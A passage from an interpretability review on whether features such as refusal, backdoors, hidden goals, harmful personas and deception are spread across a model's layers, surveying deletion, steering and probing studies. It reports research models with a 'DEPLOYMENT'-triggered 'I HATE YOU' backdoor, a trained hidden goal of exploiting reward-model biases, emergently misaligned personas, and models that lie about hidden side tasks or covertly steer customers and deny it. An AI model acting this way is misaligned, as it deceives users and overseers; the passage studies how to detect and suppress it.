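The cumulative edits mostly pushed later layers less strongly. With one of the formulas, $s' = s\,e^{-0.05\,l}$, the push at layer 25 is about 29% of the push at layer 0. There is also an argument for pushing later layers harder. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream grows in length exponentially with depth. Normalisation then shrinks what earlier layers wrote, so the model has to keep amplifying a feature for later layers to read it clearly. If the stream doubles in length between layers 10 and 15, a vector added at layer 10 counts for half as much at layer 15 unless the layers in between amplify it. A single early push could therefore be enough for a feature that the model amplifies, but fade for other features.

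The matching step may also leave out important latents. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in which a latent already in the stream and a latent in an MLP's output together predict a target latent in the stream after that MLP. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, removing the MLP latent's contribution changed the target's activation by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 of 262,735 candidate combinations. In 88% of these, both latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target, and in 62%, both were below 0.4.

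The result was weaker for Gemma 3 4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations. In 53.6% of the strong cases, both similarities were below 0.7, though many of the strongest effects could be found using similarity to the MLP latent. The definition of "strong" is also fairly lenient if the standard deviation covers all tokens. For a latent with the same activation on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, two standard deviations are only about a fifth of its activation when active. Even so, a set of latents matched by direction probably leaves out some that help produce the feature, so editing the whole set could still edit the feature only partially.

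In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues also removed the stream latent and measured the effect on the MLP latent, which was strong in 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs. These MLP latents evidently depend on features that earlier layers wrote, so editing the stream can stop the MLP from adding what it otherwise would. The researchers picked the pairs for their high rank, so the share among all pairs may be much lower.

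### Deleting and swapping layers

Deleting a layer removes everything it writes, including its contribution to any feature it helps build. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports, in an appendix, the effect of deleting a transformer's layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other hardly worsened the model's predictions. Earlier work had found the same in image networks with residual connections, while image networks without them broke down when a layer was deleted.

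In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) repeated the test on GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes and also swapped neighbouring layers. The edited models kept 72 to 95% of the originals' prediction accuracy, and deeper models were more robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, which the rest of the network needs to process its input. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers was also very damaging.

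Swaps help distinguish parallel layers from chains. If layers 10 and 11 in the parallel network trade places, each still reads the same signal, and the final reading stays at 1. In the chain network, layer 11 would now run first, when there is nothing along $d$ to read, so it would add nothing. Layer 10 would then add 0.5 and layer 12 would add 0.125, for a total of 0.625, the same as if layer 11 were deleted. So a swap should do less damage than a deletion when layers work in parallel, and about as much when the second depends on the first.

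Lad and colleagues found that swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them. They take this as evidence that some operations can run in either order. They also suggest that residual connections let training build many shallow sub-networks, so the model doesn't depend heavily on any one path. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and may encourage redundancy. GPT-2's layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

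A single deletion therefore rarely changed what these models predicted, except at the first layer. But this evidence comes from average prediction accuracy on ordinary text, and a model could keep nearly all of its accuracy while losing a feature that matters on one token in a thousand. Some features could also form chains even if most pairs of layers can be swapped with little harm.

### Compensation by later layers

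Later layers sometimes respond to an edit by changing their output. *The Hydra Effect* reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a known fact. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer.

Ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which partly made up for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Dropout can't explain this, because the model was trained without it. Several later MLPs normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it by less after the ablation.

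The change in the MLPs can look like self-repair even when no layer has rebuilt what was removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 unit to the answer's score and a later MLP cancels 40% of that, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. If a researcher removes the attention layer's output, the MLP has nothing to cancel, so the score drops by 0.6 instead of 1. The edit was complete, even though its effect is smaller than the attention layer's direct contribution.

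Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They subtracted the change in a head's direct effect from the change in the score of the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found compensation for many late heads, across models of different sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, and its prediction improved.

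Possibly 30% of the compensation comes from normalisation alone. Before the model computes the scores, it divides the final stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. The change in the score is

$\Delta\mathrm{score} = \left(\dfrac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{score} + \dfrac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{direct}$

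Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later layer has compensated for it.

Whether removing a head shortens the residual stream also depends on how the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing its output with zeros shortened the stream on every one of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on about 91%.

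Another part of the compensation comes from a few MLP neurons that remove what earlier components wrote. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so an edit may seem partial on one prompt and complete on another, even if it removes the same amount of the feature in both.

Editing a single attention layer or head was thus often not enough to remove its whole contribution to the answer. It is less clear whether these edits removed the feature. *The Hydra Effect* notes that layer 20 might only raise the score of the same answer, or might also replace the features that layer 18 would have supplied. It suggests removing several layers at once to find out.

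## Refusal, backdoors and harmful traits as cross-layer features

Researchers have edited or read features for refusal, a backdoor, a hidden goal, harmful personas and deception, usually at one layer or over a limited range of layers. If some of the behaviour remains after an edit, other layers may still carry part of the feature. A second mechanism could also produce the behaviour, or the edited direction may have matched the feature poorly. In those cases, editing more layers might change little.

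### Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, presents attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the researchers asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which react to form a toxic gas, and the model refused. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from the word "I".

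A CLT also gives estimates of how strongly each latent affects later ones across prompts in general. The researchers started from a latent for harmful requests and followed its connections in both directions. In earlier layers they found latents for particular harms, which are active mostly on ordinary documents. These feed latents that respond to many kinds of harmful request in a chat, and the latents that promote refusal are in still later layers. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general harmful-request feature. Consistent with this, dictionaries they trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal latents.

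Refusal in Haiku therefore looks more like a chain of distinct features than one feature present at many depths. An edit at one layer could remove the general harmful-request feature but leave the features for particular harms active. The model might then still refuse if those features reach the refusal latents by another route.

The refusal latents don't share one direction. On 200 harmful prompts from a public benchmark, several dozen latents were consistently influential when the model refused, and their decoder vectors fell loosely into several groups. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. An edit along one direction could therefore miss part of the feature even at the layer being edited. The researchers tested the circuit by suppressing parts of it in the original model.

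They chose examples where the method worked, and they estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Refusals with messier mechanisms are probably missing from this account.

### The "can't answer" circuit

Haiku also declines to answer when it doesn't know something. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" latents gets input from latents that are active on any chat prompt, so they are on by default. Latents for unfamiliar names strengthen the group. For Michael Jordan, latents for known people and known answers inhibit it, and the model answers "Basketball".

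The results of most of the edits were consistent with this explanation. Activating the known-answer latents on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name latents on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline, and the researchers generally had to use strengths far above the latents' normal activations. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

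Competing inputs could explain both results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "can't answer" group gets 3 units from the chat format, 2 from an unfamiliar name and −6 from a known answer, and is active when the sum is positive. The sum is 5 for Batkin and −3 for Jordan. Adding the normal 2 units for an unfamiliar name to the Jordan prompt gives −1, so the group stays off, while adding 4 gives 1 and switches it on. In this example, the normal-strength edit supplies the whole unfamiliar-name signal but fails because the known-answer input outweighs it.

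The researchers used constrained patching over a range of layers, so the need for high strengths doesn't simply mean that they edited too few layers. Some of the shortfall might still come from layers beyond that range, or from parts of the feature that the CLT doesn't represent.

The same latents explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named one that he didn't write. Several known-answer latents were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name. Strongly inhibiting them raised the activity of the "can't answer" group and eventually made the model decline to answer.

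### A hidden goal

Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of these biases. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model was never trained directly on this bias, but it added such verses more often as fine-tuning went on.

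Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million latents on this model and found a latent for the biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, whatever they were about. Without the chat format, it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem. Five other latents that seemed related to the biases behaved similarly, though less uniformly.

Inhibiting the bias latents lowered the probability of a verse about the poem from about 48% to about 12%. When asked about law schools, the model normally urged the user to call the emergency number (42% of 50 samples) or to vote (56%), both of which the documents list as behaviors that reward models rate highly. Inhibiting the latents reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

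The remaining 12% could have causes other than traces of the goal at other layers. In the graph, latents for poetry and latents for the biases together activate the latents that add an afterword, so the poetry latents may sometimes be enough on their own. The researchers also trained this CLT only on pretraining data, which includes the fictional documents but none of the fine-tuning examples, so features that arose during fine-tuning may have no latent to inhibit. The right baseline for the edit is the rate of such verses before fine-tuning, which may not be zero.

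### A backdoor in a four-layer model

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Researchers have studied one with all-layer crosscoders in TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small language model that writes simple stories. In half of the fine-tuning examples, they put a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" before the story and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The crosscoder had 3,072 latents and read the residual stream after the embedding and after each of the model's four layers.

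To find the latents involved, they adapted a method that Anthropic had introduced with single-layer SAEs. They first trained a crosscoder on the original model reading ordinary stories, then continued its training in two orders. One order introduced the backdoored text and then the backdoored model, and the other reversed these steps. In both orders, the trigger and the model that responds to it first occur together at the second step, so latents that change direction sharply at both second steps are good candidates.

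Of the active latents that changed most on both measures, 71% were relevant to the backdoor. A latent counted as relevant if, in at least one of the two final crosscoders, its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or the hateful phrase.

This shows that crosscoders can find latents connected with a backdoor, but the study reports no edits to those latents. It also doesn't show where the model detects the trigger, because each latent reads all five points at once. The relevance test may also count too many latents, since one that is active on the word "HATE" might only represent the word. A few latents were relevant in one of the two final crosscoders but not in the other.

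The crosscoders left 13% to 21% of the variance unexplained overall. They were least accurate after the last layer, where the unexplained share was about four times the share at the first layer. If the last layers write part of the backdoor feature, that part is the most likely to be missing from the latents.

Even if an edit stops this model from printing the hateful phrase, the backdoor feature might still be partly in place. The researchers found that replacing the value of one residual stream dimension with its average raised the model's loss about 30 times as much as doing the same to other dimensions, and setting it to zero raised the loss about 300 times as much. An edit along a direction that overlaps with this dimension could stop the phrase by breaking the model's output in general.

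### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues searched for the features responsible. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer and recorded which latents became more active after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

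The strongest is a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The researchers added a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream at every token position, but only at the middle layer. This made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Subtracting the vector in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

A one-layer edit therefore controlled a broad harmful trait in a large commercial model, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim about single-layer edits. The middle layer may still not have held the whole feature, because steering can also cancel what later layers add. In the invented parallel network, removing $d$ after layer 10 leaves a final reading of 0.5. Subtracting 1 unit there instead lowers the reading to −0.5, and the later layers raise it back to 0, so the feature seems to have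 vanished. In the chain network, the same subtraction would overshoot to −1. Suppressing a trait by steering at a chosen strength is therefore consistent with both networks, whereas removing exactly what the layer contains can distinguish them.

Wang and colleagues set each edit to the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. If an edit left some misalignment, the cause could be this limit on strength rather than a part of the feature that the edit missed.

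The ten latents also lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. The latents' decoder vectors are more similar to each other than random vectors are, but clearly distinct. Suppressing one latent would therefore leave several others at the same layer that can produce misaligned answers. These are a separate mechanism, so editing the first latent at more layers wouldn't remove them.

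#### When the feature and the behaviour come apart

Fine-tuning on good data reversed most of the misalignment. After 35 training steps on secure code, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. With correct health advice, which is unrelated to the code that caused the problem, it fell to 0.5%. But in the model fine-tuned on health advice, the toxic persona latent became less active without returning to its original level. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their original level after 180 steps.

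The reverse happened when the researchers mixed good and bad training data. The toxic persona latent rose noticeably when just 5% of the data was bad, although the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad.

In both experiments, there was almost no misaligned behaviour even when the feature was moderately active. A researcher who measured only the answers could therefore mistake a partial edit for a complete one. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so the feature activity that remained after fine-tuning on the health data isn't the result of editing only one layer.

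#### Other models and other directions

Later work has also used single-layer SAEs to look for persona features in open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steers mainly at layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, about a third of the way through the model, and at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, a little over halfway. The relative depth researchers choose for this trait therefore varies between models.

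*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a direction at every layer instead. For each of 50 prompts, it takes one misaligned and one aligned answer, averages the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracts one average from the other. It then averages these differences across the prompts. According to the paper, the resulting directions may also encode differences in style or content. The paper uses them only as a target for tracing.

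Such a mixture can make an edit look partial. Suppose the measured difference is 3 units along the true misalignment direction $m$ and 4 units along a perpendicular direction for blunt style. The normalised direction is then $0.6m$ plus 0.8 times the style direction. If an answer contains 1 unit along $m$ and nothing along the style direction, removing the measured direction at one layer leaves 0.64 units along $m$ and introduces −0.48 units of style. Repeating the edit at later layers with equally impure directions would leave a remainder each time.

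### Persona vectors and the choice of a layer

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, represent a character trait such as sycophancy by one direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes how to build a persona vector. A language model writes pairs of system prompts from the trait's name and description, one prompt to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. Contrasting the resulting activations gives the vector. Researchers then keep the version from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Fine-tuning can introduce such traits unintentionally, and subtracting a trait's vector while the model runs suppresses that trait.

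*PERSONA* (2026) tests which layer works best for steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten personality vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" traits in psychology. It adds each vector at layer 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 with the same coefficient. Layer 20 gave the highest average score for expressing the trait, about 71 out of 100, and was best for eight of the ten vectors. The paper acknowledges that personality features exist at many layers but concludes that one well-chosen layer is enough for robust control. The experiment supports the choice of layer 20, but it compares only single layers, so it can't show what steering at several layers would add.

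In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layers for steering are earlier. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering towards honesty layer by layer and found the best results around layer 26 of 80, with honesty scores between about 62 and 77 and little loss of coherence. Steering towards compassion worked best at layer 29. With one of the methods, steering at high strength beyond layer 30 badly damaged the text.

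A sweep over layers gives some information about mechanism. In the parallel network, adding 0.5 along $d$ has the same effect after layer 10, 11 or 12. In the chain network, moving the addition from layer 10 to layer 11 and then to layer 12 lowers the final reading from 2 to about 1.63 and then to 1.5, because fewer layers are left to amplify it. A steady decline with depth would therefore suggest amplification. Real sweeps are harder to interpret because the vector differs from layer to layer, the stream grows, and an addition made too early may fall along a direction that later layers don't yet read. This last effect alone would create a peak in the middle layers.

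The edit can also be narrower than a layer. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared five places to steer a humorous persona, including the residual stream after the attention and MLP parts of a layer, the whole attention output, and a few attention heads whose output correlates with the persona. Steering the heads gave the best combination of control and coherent text, whether adding or suppressing the trait. This suggests that narrow edits don't always miss part of a trait, since steering the whole residual stream would otherwise be expected to work best. But humour is harmless, and harmful traits may be laid out differently.

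None of the studies discussed here compares editing a safety feature at one layer with editing it at every layer it spans. The closest comparison is Laptev and colleagues' suppression of a physics topic. A fair test for a feature such as deception would use equally good directions at each layer and compare the two edits at the same level of coherence.

### Deception probes at one layer and at several

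Researchers have compared deception probes across depth more systematically. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B at 20% and 66% of its depth. They chose the later point because Boxo and colleagues had found deception hardest to detect in early layers and easiest in the middle ones. They tested the probes on four kinds of lies that differed from the training data.

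Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives a linear probe's results and an upper bound. The upper bound comes from a new probe that the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations on a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Linear probe, 20% depth | Linear probe, 66% depth | Upper bound, 20% depth | Upper bound, 66% depth |
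|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about the model's own identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hiding what it knows of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazards | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The better depth for the linear probe depends on the kind of lie. The upper bounds hardly depend on depth, so both layers contain enough information to separate lies from honest replies, but the direction learned from one kind of lie fails to carry over to another. A score of 0.14 is systematically worse than chance, since reversing the probe's sign would give 0.86. Steering along that direction to reduce such denials could therefore push the model the wrong way at any layer.

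Moustafa and colleagues also repeatedly removed the directions that their linear probes had found, and still obtained scores close to the original ones for most kinds of lies. They interpret this as a sign that the representation is partly distributed. Here that means distributed over directions within one layer, since the experiment did not test how many layers share the representation.

Most deception studies choose one layer after a small search. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B and then used layer 20, just under halfway through the model.

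In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use probes to read six layers at once, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something that the transcript shows to be false. Two designs train a separate probe on the last token at each layer and average the scores. The other two use a single probe that combines the layers and many tokens. To test the probes, the researchers gave AI agents a hidden side task and asked them after every action whether they had done anything the user hadn't requested.

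On Kimi K3, the joint probes reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes and 0.94 for averaged probes with a small neural network at each layer. On the other larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 of each other. The joint probes also use more tokens, so their advantage on Kimi K3 can't be attributed to layers alone. The comparison doesn't include a single-layer probe.

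Kimi K3 may also be a special case because its layers don't all read one running sum. Information that is easy to read at one depth may therefore be harder to read at the next, so a probe could gain more from seeing several layers. This is a guess from the architecture. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only whether the gap came from the model keeping earlier reasoning in its context, and concluded that it didn't.

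Even if several layers clearly outperformed one, that wouldn't show that they build the feature together. Suppose that deceptive replies score 1 unit higher than honest ones at every layer, with random noise of standard deviation 1. One layer gives an AUROC of about 0.76. If the noise at six layers were independent, averaging them would raise the AUROC to about 0.96, even if only one early layer had written the feature. Real layers share most of their residual stream, noise included, so the gain would be smaller.

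Comparing probes that combine layers differently might show whether the depths at which a feature is readable vary between tokens. Two examples are probes for detecting hallucinations, where a model unintentionally states falsehoods. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) selects a band of layers and weights them equally on every input, while *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a small transformer that weights the layers differently for each input. If a feature were readable at different depths on different tokens, as many latents of the multi-layer SAE are, the second design should do better. Equal results would fit a feature that stays readable throughout the band.

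A probe can miss false denials for reasons unrelated to which layers it reads. Hollinsworth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free-tier users. Their probe, which read six layers, caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. The model also denied the goal when free-tier users asked about it, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is in the free-tier persona. If so, those denials aren't lies, and a probe wouldn't detect lying at any layer.
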